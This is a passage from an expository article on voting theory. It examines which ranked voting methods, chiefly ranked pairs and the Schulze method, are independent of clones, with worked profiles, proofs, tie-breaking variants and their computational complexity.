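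Multiplying the first 27-voter profile by 1,000 shows how abrupt the change can be. Officials would find the clones w, x and y, keep one, and declare it the winner over z by 3,000 votes. If one more voter submits the ranking x, z, y, w, then z falls between clones and no clone sets remain, so minimax compares all four candidates again. It elects z, whose worst defeat is by 3,001 votes, because every other candidate has a defeat of at least 5,001. One ballot out of 27,001 has changed the winner, although the closest head-to-head contest has a margin of 2,999.

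A third repair adds a check for a Condorcet winner to instant-runoff voting, which already passes the criterion. The method elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses instant-runoff voting. Tideman has the same complaint about its edges, but the method also fails the criterion outright. Suppose 40 voters rank a, c, b, another 35 rank b, c, a, and the remaining 25 put c first, with 13 preferring a to b and 12 preferring b to a. Then c beats a by 60 to 40 and b by 65 to 35, and wins as the Condorcet winner. If three clones in a cycle replace c, there is no Condorcet winner. Instant-runoff voting then eliminates all three clones, who have only 25 first places between them, and a beats b by 53 to 47. Cloning c has therefore changed the winner from c to a.

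### Eliminating candidates by their scores

Instant-runoff voting belongs to a family that Freeman and colleagues call runoff scoring rules. These methods award points for each position on a ballot, eliminate the candidate with the fewest points, recount without that candidate, and repeat until one remains. Instant-runoff voting gives one point for a first place and nothing for any other. Baldwin's method uses Borda scores and, unlike Nanson's method, eliminates only one candidate at a time. Baldwin's method is Condorcet-consistent because a Condorcet winner has only positive margins and so can never have the lowest Borda score.

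Freeman and colleagues prove that, under some mild conditions, instant-runoff voting is the only runoff scoring rule that is independent of clones. One condition is that when all voters submit the same ranking, the method can return that ranking. If third place were worth more than fourth, cloning a candidate ranked just above a third-placed candidate c would push c down to fourth, and c would lose points although no voter had changed their mind about c. The proof constructs ballots in which this loss determines who is eliminated first. Every place between first and last must therefore be worth the same, and further steps leave only instant-runoff voting and some methods that can overturn a unanimous ranking.

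The theorem applies a version of the criterion to the whole collective ranking, and Freeman and colleagues leave open whether another runoff scoring rule could pass if only the winner mattered. Baldwin's method fails even by that standard: on the 48 ballots above, it eliminates w, v and z in turn and elects x, but without z it eliminates x first and elects y. The same article proves that Baldwin's method is the only Condorcet-consistent runoff scoring rule, so no runoff scoring rule is both Condorcet-consistent and independent of clones.

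The uniqueness result also depends on strict rankings. When ballots may contain ties, Delemazure and Peters find more than one score-based elimination method that passes the criterion, although the ones they describe are identical to instant-runoff voting when no ballot has a tie.

Freeman and colleagues describe "nested runoff voting", an elimination method that does not use scores. It reverses every ballot, eliminates the instant-runoff winner of the reversed ballots, and repeats with the remaining candidates. They prove that the method is independent of clones. It is also Condorcet-consistent, because a Condorcet winner loses every head-to-head contest on the reversed ballots, and instant-runoff voting never elects such a candidate.

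## The proof for ranked pairs and the problem of ties

Tideman wanted a cycle among clones to affect only the choice among the clones. His solution, ranked pairs, orders all the candidates and gives larger majorities priority over smaller ones.

### The algorithm

Ranked pairs has three steps:

1. List every head-to-head majority, from the largest margin to the smallest.
2. Go down the list and accept each majority, unless it would complete a cycle with majorities already accepted. In that case skip it.
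3. Elect the candidate who has no accepted defeat.

Take the 27-voter profile on which minimax fails even when restricted to the Schwartz set, with the clones v, w and x. Tideman describes the same procedure as crossing out rankings. Five candidates allow 120 rankings, and each accepted majority eliminates those that contradict it:

| Margin | Majority | Decision | Rankings left |
|---|---|---|---|
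| 11 | w over x | accept | 60 |
| 9 | v over w | accept | 20 |
| 7 | x over v | skip | 20 |
| 5 | y over z | accept | 10 |
| 3 | v, w and x over y | accept all three | 1 |
| 1 | z over v, w and x | skip all three | 1 |

The method skips x's win over v because it has already put v above w and w above x. The one remaining ranking is v, w, x, y, z, so v wins. If v withdraws, w wins, if w withdraws, x wins, and if x withdraws, v wins, so a clone wins in every case.

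Ranked pairs also handles the 48-voter profile on which five other methods fail. It accepts the wins of v and w over x (18), then x's wins over y and z (16), and then has to skip the wins of y and z over v and w (14). So v or w wins, whichever clones are running.

The method also has the other three properties in Tideman's survey. It is Condorcet-consistent because nobody beats a Condorcet winner, so that candidate's wins can't complete a cycle. It is monotonic because moving the winner up a ballot can only strengthen the winner's majorities and weaken any majorities against the winner. It is resolvable because, if several rankings tie, adding one ballot that copies any of them makes that ranking the only result.

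### Why deleting a clone does not change the winning side

In 1987 Tideman proved that ranked pairs is independent of clones provided that no head-to-head contest is tied and that two contests have the same margin only where clones make this unavoidable. In the profile above, v, w and x all beat y by 3, which is allowed because clones always have the same margin against an outsider. Two unrelated contests that both had a margin of 5 would break the second condition.

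The proof compares any two rankings by the largest majority on which they disagree. The better ranking is the one that agrees with that majority. By this standard, the algorithm's ranking is better than every other. Suppose instead that it contradicted the largest majority on which it and some rival ranking disagree. The algorithm must then have skipped that majority because a chain of larger ones ruled it out. But the rival agrees with the algorithm's ranking on all larger majorities, so the same chain forces the rival to contradict that majority too, and the two rankings would not disagree on it.

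Tideman's formula for the method compares rankings only by the largest margin that each one contradicts, which is slightly too coarse. Read literally, it would let z share first place in the example. The ranking z, v, w, x, y contradicts y's win over z, but the largest margin it contradicts is x's margin of 7 over v, which is also the largest that v, w, x, y, z contradicts. In his verbal description and the proof, Tideman also compares the smaller margins, as the algorithm does.

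The first step of the proof is to show that the best ranking never puts an outsider between clones. In the ranking v, y, z, w, x, the outsiders y and z separate the clones v and w. Suppose the clones beat y by 3 and lose to z by 1. Moving w up to just below v changes only its order relative to y and z. The new ranking is better because it places w above y, in agreement with the larger of the two results. If the larger result had been a defeat for the clones, moving v down to just above w would have improved the ranking instead. Any ranking that separates clones can be improved in one of these ways.

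The second step is to delete a clone. This can change the order of the remaining clones, as it does when w withdraws and x moves ahead of v. It cannot change the order of the outsiders or the position of the group among them. If it did, the best ranking of the remaining candidates would be better than the old order at some majority involving an outsider. Putting the deleted clone back with the others would then give a ranking of all the candidates better than the original, which is impossible because the original was the best. So an outsider that was first stays first, and if a clone was first, one of the remaining clones is first.

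### The conjecture about ties

When unrelated contests have equal margins, the algorithm does not define an order for them. The 1987 rule is to try every possible order of the tied majorities. Any candidate who finishes first under at least one order is a winner, and if there are several winners, a voter drawn at random breaks the tie, as described earlier.

Tideman could see no good reason why ties should make the method violate the criterion. He looked for a counterexample, found none, and conjectured that the method was independent of clones in every profile. But he did find a profile with three voters in which the first step of the proof can fail. The rankings were w, x, y, z; x, y, z, w; and z, y, w, x. Here y and z are clones, and every contest has a margin of 1. If the method considers z over w, w over x and x over y first, it produces the ranking z, w, x, y, which puts two outsiders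 between the clones. The criterion still holds in this profile, because all four candidates can win, and w, x and y can all still win if z withdraws.

Zavist and Tideman refuted the conjecture two years later with seven candidates and nine voters:

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | d, e, b, b′, f, a, c |
| 2 | e, b, b′, f, c, a, d |
| 3 | b, b′, f, c, a, d, e |
| 4 | c, f, a, d, e, b, b′ |
| 5 | d, c, a, e, b, b′, f |
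| 6 | a, b′, b, c, d, e, f |
| 7 | a, c, b′, b, d, e, f |
| 8 | f, e, a, c, b′, b, d |
| 9 | f, e, b′, b, d, c, a |

The clones are b and b′. Ten of the 21 contests have a margin of 3 and the other 11 have a margin of 1. The ten larger majorities are:

- a, b, b′ and c over d
- d over e
- e over b and b′
- b and b′ over f
- f over a

To win, a has to overcome its defeats to f, by a margin of 3, and to c, by a margin of 1. The method will skip f's win over a only if it has already accepted a chain leading from a down to f. The only chain strong enough runs from a to d, e, one of the clones, and then f, which requires a clone below e. To get above c, a needs another chain, and the only candidates who beat c are b, b′ and f. Since f is already near the bottom, the chain has to run from a through a clone to c, which requires a clone above c.

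With two clones, a can have both. Suppose the method first considers the wins of a, b and c over d, then d over e, e over b′, and b′ over f. It accepts all six and must then skip f over a, e over b and b′ over d. Suppose that, among the contests with a margin of 1, it considers a over b and b over c before c over a. The final ranking is a, b, c, d, e, b′, f, and a wins.

If b′ withdraws, b cannot be both above c and below e, because c's win over d and d's win over e put c above e. So a cannot win under any order of the tied majorities. Deleting a clone has removed the non-clone a from the set of winners, which violates the condition on non-clones.

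Without b′, the candidates who can win are b, c, e and f. With b′, a can win too. If a random voter's ballot then breaks the tie, a wins when that voter is number 6 or 7, so cloning b raises a's chance of winning from zero to two in nine. This comes at the expense of b and c, whom voters 6 and 7 would otherwise have elected. However, Zavist and Tideman's argument also implies that cloning a single candidate can add outsiders to the set of winners but never remove them.

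### Stacks

To repair the method, Zavist and Tideman first defined it in a third way, which is equivalent to the algorithm. In their definition, x attains y through a ranking if a chain of candidates runs down the ranking from x to y, and each candidate's margin over the next is at least as large as y's margin over x. A ranking is a stack if every candidate attains everyone ranked lower through it. The candidates who head a stack are those who win under ranked pairs for at least one order of the ties.

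In the first example, the ranking v, w, x, y, z is a stack. The largest majority against it is x's win over v by 7, and the chain from v to w to x has larger margins, 9 and 11. In the counterexample, a, b, c, d, e, b′, f is also a stack. It places a above f although f beats a by 3, but the chain a, d, e, b′, f consists of four wins by 3, and the definition only requires margins at least as large as the opposing one.

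Every ranking the algorithm produces is a stack, because the algorithm skips a majority only when accepted majorities of at least the same size already form a chain the other way. Conversely, the algorithm produces any given stack if we break every tie in favour of the majorities that agree with it.

### Breaking ties with one voter's ballot

In the counterexample, a wins because the method processes e's win over b′ early and e's win over b late, although b and b′ are clones. Zavist and Tideman therefore required the order of tied pairs to be "impartial", meaning that if the pair w and y comes before the pair x and y, then the pair w and z must also come before the pair x and z, for any other opponent z.

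They take this order from one voter's ranking. They write each pair with the voter's preferred candidate first, then sort the pairs as a dictionary sorts two-letter words, with the voter's ranking as the alphabet. If a contest is exactly tied, the voter's preferred candidate counts as the winner.

Voter 2 ranks the candidates e, b, b′, f, c, a, d, so the pairs containing e come first, and the method accepts e over b, e over b′ and d over e. It then accepts b over f but skips b over d, and does the same for b′. Next it accepts f over a and c over d, and skips a over d. The final ranking is c, d, e, b, b′, f, a, so c wins and the clones are together. Without b′, the order of the others is the same.

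Clones stay together because no voter separates them. Suppose the method placed some outsiders between two clones. Among these outsiders, let o be the one whose contest with the lower clone comes up first. Since the order is impartial, o's contest with the upper clone also comes up before those of the other outsiders in between. No accepted chain through the others can yet have overruled either contest, so o must have won or tied against the lower clone and lost or tied against the upper one. But o has the same margin against both clones, so both contests must be exact ties. The tie-breaking voter's ballot must then have put o below the upper clone and above the lower one, which no ballot does.

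That voter's ballot also ranks the clones together, so each clone's contests with outsiders come at the same point relative to the contests among outsiders. Deleting one clone therefore doesn't change the rest of the order, and the same side wins.

Breaking ties by an arbitrary order of the candidates, fixed in advance, would not guarantee independence of clones. Suppose one voter ranks a, b, b′ and another ranks b, b′, a. Both voters prefer b to b′, while a ties with each of them. If the fixed order is b′, a, b, the method accepts b over b′ and then b′ over a, so b wins. If b′ withdraws, the fixed order puts a above b, and a wins. With the first voter's ballot as the tie-breaker, a wins whether or not b′ stands, and with the second voter's ballot b wins in both cases.

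A ballot with ties is less useful for this purpose. Zavist and Tideman break the ties at random, which is safe under their definition of clones because no voter can rank an outsider equal to a clone. Under the wider definition, a random tie-break could place an outsider between two clones, and the proof would no longer apply.

### What each repair costs

The most obvious drawback of using one voter's ballot is the loss of anonymity. If voters 1 and 2 in the counterexample exchange ballots, the profile still contains the same nine rankings, but the winner under a method that always relies on voter 1 changes from b to c.

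Any method that always names one winner without a lottery must make some sacrifice of this kind. Döring, Brill and Heitzig (2025) point out in *The River Method* that such a method cannot be both anonymous (treating all voters alike) and neutral (treating all candidates alike), since two candidates with one vote each would then tie.

The all-tie-breaks version is anonymous and neutral, but it fails the criterion when there are ties, and its full set of winners can be very hard to find. The ten tied majorities in the counterexample have 3,628,800 possible orders. Brill and Fischer (2012), in *The Price of Neutrality for the Ranked Pairs Method*, proved that deciding whether a given candidate wins under some order is NP-complete. A proposed solution is quick to check, but no fast general method for finding one is known, and such a method would also solve every other problem whose solutions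 are quick to check. Finding a single winner is easy, because any order of the ties produces one, and checking whether a ranking is a stack is also easy.

Their proof translates a logic puzzle into an election. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "p or not q", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies them all. Each clause becomes a candidate who beats a special candidate, d, by 2. To win, d needs a chain of majorities to every clause candidate, and each chain has to pass through candidates who stand for one of the claims in the clause, such as "p is true". For every variable, the candidates for "true" and "false" are linked in a four-candidate cycle with margins of 4, 2, 4 and 2. Ranked pairs accepts both 4s and whichever 2 comes first in the tie-breaking order, then skips the other 2. The route from d through "p is true" needs one of the 2s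 and the route through "p is false" needs the other, so d can use only one of these routes. Breaking the ties therefore amounts to choosing truth values, and d can win exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

According to Brill and Fischer, nobody had settled this question before, possibly because researchers confused two versions of the method. Most computational work had used a fixed order to break ties, which is fast but not neutral, and some published proofs had wrongly assumed that the neutral version was just as fast. Some confusion remains, as Döring and colleagues write that Tideman originally used a fixed order, although his 1987 article considers every order.

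*Computing the Schulze Method for Large-Scale Preference Data Sets* (2025) proves that finding the ranked pairs winner under a fixed tie-breaking order is P-complete. One computer can therefore find the winner in a reasonable time, but dividing the work among many computers probably would not speed it up much.

The full set of winners can still be computed in practice, although the problem is hard in the worst case. In *Practical Algorithms for Multi-Stage Voting Rules with Parallel Universes Tiebreaking*, Wang, Sikdar and colleagues (2019) wrote programs that search through the possible tie-breaks and abandon a branch once it can add no new winners. They tested them on 14,875 difficult random profiles with ten candidates and ten voters, and on real ballots. They also turned the definition of a stack into an optimisation problem for standard software, but the direct search was usually faster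 by orders of magnitude. Even so, *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting* (2021) includes the one-voter version in its simulations because the full set is so hard to calculate.

Instant-runoff voting has the same difficulty if we ask for every candidate who could win under some way of breaking ties. But *Conquering the Multiverse* (Malanowski, 2025) shows that all such winners can be computed quickly for the River method, which resembles ranked pairs but accepts at most one defeat per candidate.

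Ranked pairs can be made fast, anonymous, neutral and independent of clones by running the version that breaks ties with one voter's ballot once for each voter, and counting everyone who wins at least once as a winner. *Split Cycle* credits this idea to Tideman. The result is anonymous because no voter has a special role. When a clone is removed, each tie-breaking ballot that made an outsider win still makes that outsider win, and each one that made a clone win makes one of the remaining clones win. The combined set of winners therefore meets both of Tideman's conditions.

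In the counterexample, b wins when the ballot of voter 1, 4 or 5 breaks the ties, c wins with that of voter 2, 8 or 9, and e wins with that of voter 3, 6 or 7. The union of these results is b, c and e, whether or not b′ stands. If the group needs a single winner, it can draw one voter at random and use that voter's result, so each of the three candidates has a one-third chance. Tideman's original procedure also draws a voter, but only after working out the full set of tied winners, by which point b′ has already brought a into the tie.

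| Version | Independent of clones | Anonymous | Neutral | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every order of ties | not always | yes | yes | no |
| One order fixed in advance | not always | yes | no | yes |
| One voter's ballot | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Union over all voters' ballots | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The union has a drawback too, because it often leaves a tie that the one-voter version would have settled. This drawback seems minor, since an election this close needs a lottery or a casting vote under any anonymous and neutral method. The versions also differ in whether they elect the best clone, the subject of composition consistency.

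### How often ties matter

All these versions agree when no two margins are equal and no contest is tied. *Split Cycle* notes that the share of profiles with that property approaches one as the number of voters grows. How quickly it does so depends on the number of candidates. Nine voters can produce only five different margins, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so some of the 21 contests in the counterexample had to have equal margins. With seven candidates, every margin can be different only if there are at least 41 voters.

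Even large electorates can produce equal margins. If 10,000 voters ranked ten candidates at random, a rough calculation gives about 11 pairs of equal margins. With a million voters, it gives about one. Real voters are less evenly divided, so their margins vary more and coincide less often.

Most ties between margins are harmless, because a Condorcet winner comes first however the method breaks them, and nearly all the American elections in *BallotRank* had one. The 1989 failure requires a majority cycle, a clone set and equal margins in the right places. I think the choice among the four versions can be ignored in a public election with thousands of voters, except that the law should specify in advance how ties are resolved.

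Ties matter more for small groups, such as committees and juries, and for programs that combine a few rankings. These often have more pairs of candidates than possible margins, so some pairs must have equal margins. In a collection of real ballots that included elections, film rankings and sports results, Wang and colleagues found that 9.2 percent of profiles had more than one possible winner under instant-runoff voting, depending on how ties were broken. The figure for ranked pairs may be quite different, but the result shows that ties can affect the winner in practice.

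Maushagen, Niclaus and colleagues, in *Toward Completing the Picture of Control in Schulze and Ranked Pairs Elections*, suggest that the handling of ties may explain why so few groups use ranked pairs. I doubt this is the main reason, because the version that breaks ties with one voter's ballot has been available since 1989 and is easy to run. A committee of nine could draw one member's ballot, use it to order the tied majorities, and count the rest by hand.

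## The proof for the Schulze method

Ties cause trouble for ranked pairs because the method has to take the majorities in some order. The Schulze method needs no such order, because it compares two candidates by the strongest chain of head-to-head wins from each to the other. Equal margins do not make those comparisons ambiguous.

### Paths and their strengths

A path from x to y is a list of different candidates that starts with x and ends with y. Its strength is the smallest margin that any candidate on the list has over the next. We write p(x, y) for the strength of the strongest path from x to y. Candidate x beats y on paths if p(x, y) is greater than p(y, x), and a candidate wins if no other candidate beats them on paths.

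A path may include a loss, which makes its strength negative. In the 27-voter profile where minimax elects z, z loses to each of the clones w, x and y by 3. Every path from z begins with one of those losses, so its strength is at most −3. Among the clones, w beats x by 9, x beats y by 13 and y beats w by 5.

To find the strongest paths, Schulze uses the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, a standard procedure for finding the best routes through a network. It starts with the margin matrix and takes each candidate i in turn as a possible stopover. For every pair of other candidates j and k, it replaces p(j, k) with the smaller of p(j, i) and p(i, k) whenever that is an improvement. Only three entries change in this profile:

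| Stopover | Path | Margins along it | Old strength | New strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | y, w, x | 5, 9 | −13 | 5 |
| x | w, x, y | 9, 13 | −5 | 9 |
| y | x, y, w | 13, 5 | −9 | 5 |

The stopover z improves nothing. The final strengths, from the candidate in each row to the candidate in each column, are:

| | w | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **w** | – | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| **x** | 5 | – | 13 | 3 |
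| **y** | 5 | 5 | – | 3 |
| **z** | −3 | −3 | −3 | – |

So w beats x and y on paths by 9 to 5, beats z by 3 to −3, and wins. The full order is w, x, y, z.

The algorithm needs 24 comparisons for four candidates and 720 for ten. It must check all the pairs for one intermediate candidate before moving to the next, or a single pass may miss a path. Different computers can also calculate the paths from different candidates, so the work is easier to share than it is for ranked pairs.

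Two of the properties in Tideman's survey follow quickly from the definition of the Schulze method. The method is Condorcet-consistent because a Condorcet winner has a positive direct path to every other candidate, while every path to the Condorcet winner ends with a loss. It is monotonic because moving the winner up a ballot can only strengthen the winner's links to others and weaken their links to the winner, and all other links stay the same.

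Schulze presents the method as a small modification of minimax, and in simulations the two nearly always elect the same winner. In effect, the Schulze method applies minimax's standard to groups. A group's worst defeat is the largest margin by which any outsider beats any member. The strength p(x, y) equals the smallest worst defeat among the groups that contain y but not x. In the 27-voter profile, no outsider beats any member of the group w, x and y, so z has no positive path to any of them.

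### Why clones cannot change the winning side

The proof compares an election that includes several clones with one in which a single candidate replaces them. It shows that the strongest paths between the clones, or their replacement, and the other candidates have the same strengths in both elections, as do the strongest paths among the other candidates.

All clones have the same margin against any given outsider. If a path from one outsider to another passes through the clone set, a single clone can replace everything from the first clone on the path to the last, including any outsiders between them. The links into and out of the set keep their margins and no links are added, so the path's weakest link cannot become weaker. On a path from a clone to an outsider, only the last clone matters, and on a path from an outsider to a clone, only the first. Every such path therefore has a counterpart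 that is at least as strong and contains only one clone. Conversely, when clones replace a single candidate, every path in the original election still exists, with any one of the clones in that candidate's place.

The other 27-voter profile, on which minimax fails even within the Schwartz set, shows what this achieves. The clones v, w and x form a cycle with margins of 9, 11 and 7. Each of them beats y by 3, y beats z by 5, and z beats each of them by 1. The path v, w, x, y, z has margins of 9, 11, 3 and 5, so its strength is 3. Without the detour, the path v, y, z has margins of 3 and 5 and the same strength. The strengths between the sides are:

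| From | To | Strongest path | Strength | Strength in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a clone | y | direct | 3 | 1 |
| a clone | z | through y | 3 | 1 |
| y | z | direct | 5 | 1 |

These figures are the same whether one, two or three of the clones stand, and they do not include the margins of 9, 11 and 7. Every clone beats y and z on paths, so a clone wins. When all three stand, the winner is v, as under ranked pairs.

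An outsider's result therefore does not change. An outsider wins if no other candidate beats it on paths, and none of those comparisons depends on how many clones there are. If some outsider beat the single candidate, it also beats every clone, so no clone wins. If no outsider beat the single candidate, no outsider beats any clone. The proof must still rule out a cycle in which the clones all beat one another and none of them wins.

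This cannot happen, because beating on paths, unlike beating head to head, is transitive. Suppose a beats b on paths and b beats c, but a does not beat c. Let m be the smaller of p(a, b) and p(b, c). The path from a to c through b has strength at least m, so p(a, c) is at least m. Since a does not beat c, p(c, a) is also at least m. If m is p(a, b), then the path from b through c to a is at least as strong as p(a, b), so a does not beat b. If m is p(b, c), then the path from c through a to b is at least as strong as p(b, c), so b does not beat c. Both cases contradict the assumption. At least one clone is therefore unbeaten by the others, and that clone wins. The same argument, applied to all the candidates, shows that every election has a winner.

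The proof does not require the margins to differ, so the Schulze method does not need a tie rule like the one Zavist and Tideman added to ranked pairs. The proof also covers ballots with ties, because Schulze uses the wider definition of clones.

The nine-voter profile that refuted Tideman's conjecture about ties illustrates the difference. A chain of wins, each by 3, runs from c through d, e, either clone (b or b′) and f to a, so c has a path of strength 3 to every other candidate. Only b, b′ and f beat c, each by 1, so no path to c is stronger than 1. The Schulze method therefore elects c alone. If b′ withdraws, the chain still runs through b, and c still wins.

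The set of Schulze winners is thus independent of clones, anonymous, neutral and quick to compute. Ranked pairs has all four properties only if the count is run once for each voter's ballot.

Berker and colleagues nevertheless find an advantage for ranked pairs. They define a stricter standard, "obvious" independence of clones, which concerns how easily people can see from the course of the count that adding a clone is pointless. Instant-runoff voting and ranked pairs meet it because both have natural rounds, each of which eliminates one candidate or accepts one majority. The Schulze method has no such rounds. Even when all the path strengths are known, whoever runs the count must choose an order in which to compare them, and Berker and colleagues prove that no way of running it meets their standard. Their proof uses "pseudo-clones", candidates who are not clones but, like clones, have the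 same head-to-head results against all the others. The finding may matter for explaining the method to voters, but it does not affect who wins.

### Breaking the remaining ties

The Schulze method always has a single winner when no contest is tied and no two contests have the same margin. Schulze uses this to prove that the share of profiles with several winners approaches zero as the number of voters grows. But clones have equal margins against outsiders, so the method can leave two clones tied with each other in an electorate of any size. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* tests the method, among others, for choosing the best clone.

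In small elections, the strongest paths between two candidates can also be equally strong in both directions. Suppose two voters rank a, b, c, two rank b, c, a, and one ranks c, a, b. Then b beats c by 3 votes, while a beats b and c beats a by 1 each. The strongest path from a to b has strength 1, and so does the strongest path from b to a, which goes through c. Candidates a and b therefore tie for first place, and the Schulze method ranks b above c.

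Drawing lots between the winners would give a and b a one-half chance each, but would reward cloning. If b2 is added next to b on every ballot and three of the five voters prefer b to b2, the margin between the two is only 1, and b2 has a path of strength 1 back to b through c and a. Now a, b and b2 all tie, so the chance that b or b2 wins rises to two in three. Tideman's remedy for ranked pairs, electing a randomly drawn voter's favourite among the tied candidates, works here too. Three of the five voters prefer a to both b and b2, so a has a three-in-five chance with or without b2.

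Schulze does not adopt this remedy, because it conflicts with reversal symmetry, the principle that reversing every ballot should also reverse the result. If the five voters reverse their ballots, a and c tie, and three of the five reversed ballots rank a above c. So a would have a 60 percent chance of being the best candidate and a 60 percent chance of being the worst.

His own procedure uses the drawn ballot to order the links, as the one-voter version of ranked pairs does, rather than to choose directly between the winners. When two links have equal margins and the drawn voter agrees with only one of them, that link counts as stronger. If the voter agrees with both or neither, the next voter drawn decides. In the five-voter profile, the links to compare are a over b and c over a. The two a, b, c voters agree only with the first, which makes a the winner, and the two b, c, a voters agree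 only with the second, which makes b the winner. The c, a, b voter agrees with both, so one of the other four decides. Each side therefore has a one-half chance, with or without b2.

One exception is unavoidable. If every voter ranks a level with b, a method that treats all candidates alike must give them equal chances of winning. Replacing b with two clones, whom every voter also ranks level with a, leaves three candidates with equal chances, so if a had one chance in two, it now has one in three. Schulze includes this exception in his definition of independence of clones for lotteries. It is hardly a fault of the method, since the ballots contain nothing to distinguish the clones from a.

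### Margins, winning votes and two other measures

The clone proof uses only the fact that the strength of a win depends on two numbers, the votes on each side. Schulze accordingly leaves the measure of strength open and describes four: the margin, the ratio of the two numbers, the winning votes and the losing votes. On the last measure, a win is stronger the fewer voters oppose it. The four can disagree only when some ballots contain ties, as in Green-Armytage's profile with unranked candidates, where they elect three different winners:

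| Measure | A over C, 45 to 43 | C over B, 29 to 26 | B over A, 55 to 45 | Weakest win | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2 | 3 | 10 | A over C | C |
| Ratio | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.22 | A over C | C |
| Winning votes | 45 | 29 | 55 | C over B | B |
| Losing votes | 43 | 26 | 45 | B over A | A |

Independence of clones gives no reason to prefer one of these measures over another, because the Schulze method satisfies it with all of them. An argument for winning votes is that minimax is meant to overrule as few voters as possible. Electing B overrules the 29 voters who prefer C to B, while electing C overrules the 45 who prefer A to C. An argument for margins is that electing C also gives the 43 voters who prefer C to A what they want, so the net loss is only 2.

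The disagreement is about how to count the 45 voters who express no preference between B and C. Under margins, ranking two candidates level has the same effect as half a vote for each. Under winning votes it does not, because if two of these voters took opposite sides, C's win over B would grow from 29 to 30 votes, although the lead would still be 3. Margins seem preferable if these voters are indifferent. If instead few people know or care about B and C, there is a case for treating 29 to 26 as weaker evidence than 45 to 43. Schulze calls the margin and the ratio the most intuitive measures, and the model statute in his monograph uses margins.

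### An election in which ranked pairs disagrees

Both methods elect the same candidate in all the profiles above in which ranked pairs has a single winner. They differ on 21 ballots that Schulze uses as his first example:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 8 | a, c, d, b |
| 2 | b, a, d, c |
| 4 | c, d, b, a |
| 4 | d, b, a, c |
| 3 | d, c, b, a |

The six margins are all different, so the result does not depend on how either method breaks ties. Ranked pairs takes the majorities in this order:

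| Margin | Majority | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | d over b | accept |
| 9 | c over b | accept |
| 7 | a over c | accept |
| 5 | b over a | skip, because a is above c and c is above b |
| 3 | c over d | accept |
| 1 | d over a | skip, because a is above c and c is above d |

The ranking is a, c, d, b, and a wins.

The Schulze method elects d. The strongest path from d to a runs through b, with margins of 17 and 5, so its strength is 5. Only c beats d directly, by a margin of 3, so no path to d is stronger than 3, and d ranks above a. Comparing strongest paths also puts d above b, by 17 to 3, and above c, by 5 to 3. The full order is d, a, c, b.

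Ranked pairs discards b's win over a because larger majorities already place a above b. The Schulze method also ranks a above b, since the path from a through c to b has strength 7. But it still uses b's win over a as a link in d's path to a, so a majority that the final ranking contradicts can help decide the winner.

There are arguments for both winners. Candidate d beats a head to head by 11 votes to 10 and has only one defeat, by 12 to 9, while a loses to d and also to b, by 13 to 8. But the ranked pairs order contradicts majorities of 5 and 1, while the Schulze order contradicts majorities of 5 and 3. Also, d wins only because b is running, although 19 of the 21 voters rank b below d and both methods put b last. Without b, a beats c by 7, c beats d by 3 and d beats a by 1, so both methods elect a.

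If all the margins differ, withdrawing the last-placed candidate in ranked pairs never changes the order of the others, because that candidate has no accepted win and so no accepted chain runs through it. Independence of clones does not require this property. The 21-voter profile has no clone set, so the criterion permits b's withdrawal to change the winner.

### Tideman's uniqueness conjecture

In 1987 Tideman conjectured that no method other than ranked pairs had all seven of its strengths: dependence only on the margin matrix, anonymity, neutrality, Condorcet consistency, monotonicity, resolvability, and independence of clones, at least when there are no awkward ties. The conjecture interested him partly because, with two candidates, majority rule is the only method that is anonymous, neutral, monotonic and resolvable. If the conjecture had been true, ranked pairs would have had a good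 claim to be the natural extension of majority rule to elections with more candidates.

The Schulze method with margins is a counterexample. Path strengths depend only on the margins and treat all voters and candidates alike, so the method has the first three properties. The arguments above show that it is also Condorcet consistent, monotonic and independent of clones. The 21-voter profile shows that it differs from ranked pairs.

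For the remaining property, resolvability, Schulze shows how to construct the deciding ballot. It ranks the chosen winner first and every other candidate below their predecessor on the winner's strongest path to them, so every link on those paths gains a vote. Where these rules leave a choice, the ballot ranks candidates with stronger paths back to the winner higher, which weakens the paths that threaten the winner most. In the five-voter profile, adding a ballot a, b, c makes a the only winner, because a then beats b by 2 and ties with c. Adding b, c, a makes b the only winner.

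The conjecture also fails in a way that Tideman could not have foreseen. If a method must be independent of clones even when there are ties, his own version of ranked pairs lacks one of the seven properties, as the nine-voter profile shows. The version that combines the results of every voter's ballot passes the criterion but needs more information than the margin matrix contains. The Schulze method has all seven properties. The case for ranked pairs over the Schulze method must therefore rest on some other property, such as that it is unaffected when the last-placed candidate withdraws.

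### From a mailing list to 200 organisations

Schulze proposed the method in 1997, ten years after Tideman's article, and people interested in voting methods discussed it on a public mailing list in 1997 and 1998. Debian, a volunteer project of about 1,000 members that produces a version of the Linux operating system, adopted it in June 2003 by 144 votes to 16. Schulze's journal article appeared online in 2010 and in print in 2011. By then the Wikimedia Foundation had used the method to elect members of its board, and the Pirate Party of Sweden had adopted it.

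Schulze thinks the criterion matters especially in referendums, because it is usually much easier to add a near-identical proposal than a near-identical candidate. In 1969 voters in what is now Thunder Bay, Canada, chose a name for their newly merged city by plurality voting. "Thunder Bay" received 15,870 votes, "Lakehead" 15,302 and "The Lakehead" 8,377, although opinion polls had shown that a majority preferred "The Lakehead" to "Thunder Bay".

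In February 2011 the Pirate Party also used the method to choose the top candidate on its list for the Berlin state election. On the 106 valid ballots, the three leading candidates beat one another in a majority cycle. All four measures of strength gave the same winner.

As of October 2026, Schulze counts more than 200 organisations with over four million members as users of his method, which he says is more than all other Condorcet methods have combined. Probably far fewer people have voted under it. His list includes professional societies that use the method in managing conference reviews, and associations that have it through a general decision-making program.

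## Other Condorcet methods that pass, and what they give up

### Methods that use only who beats whom

Some methods use only the direction of each majority, not its size. One elects every member of the Smith set, the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside the group. Another elects the Schwartz set, which combines the smallest groups that no outsider beats. It was the only Condorcet-consistent method to pass in Tideman's survey. The two sets differ only when there are exact ties. If a beats b, and c ties with both, the Smith set contains all three, but the Schwartz set leaves out b.

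Both sets are independent of clones because all clones have the same results against outsiders. A candidate belongs to the Smith set if a chain of wins or ties leads from that candidate to every other. Any clone can replace another in such a chain, as in the proof for the Schulze method.

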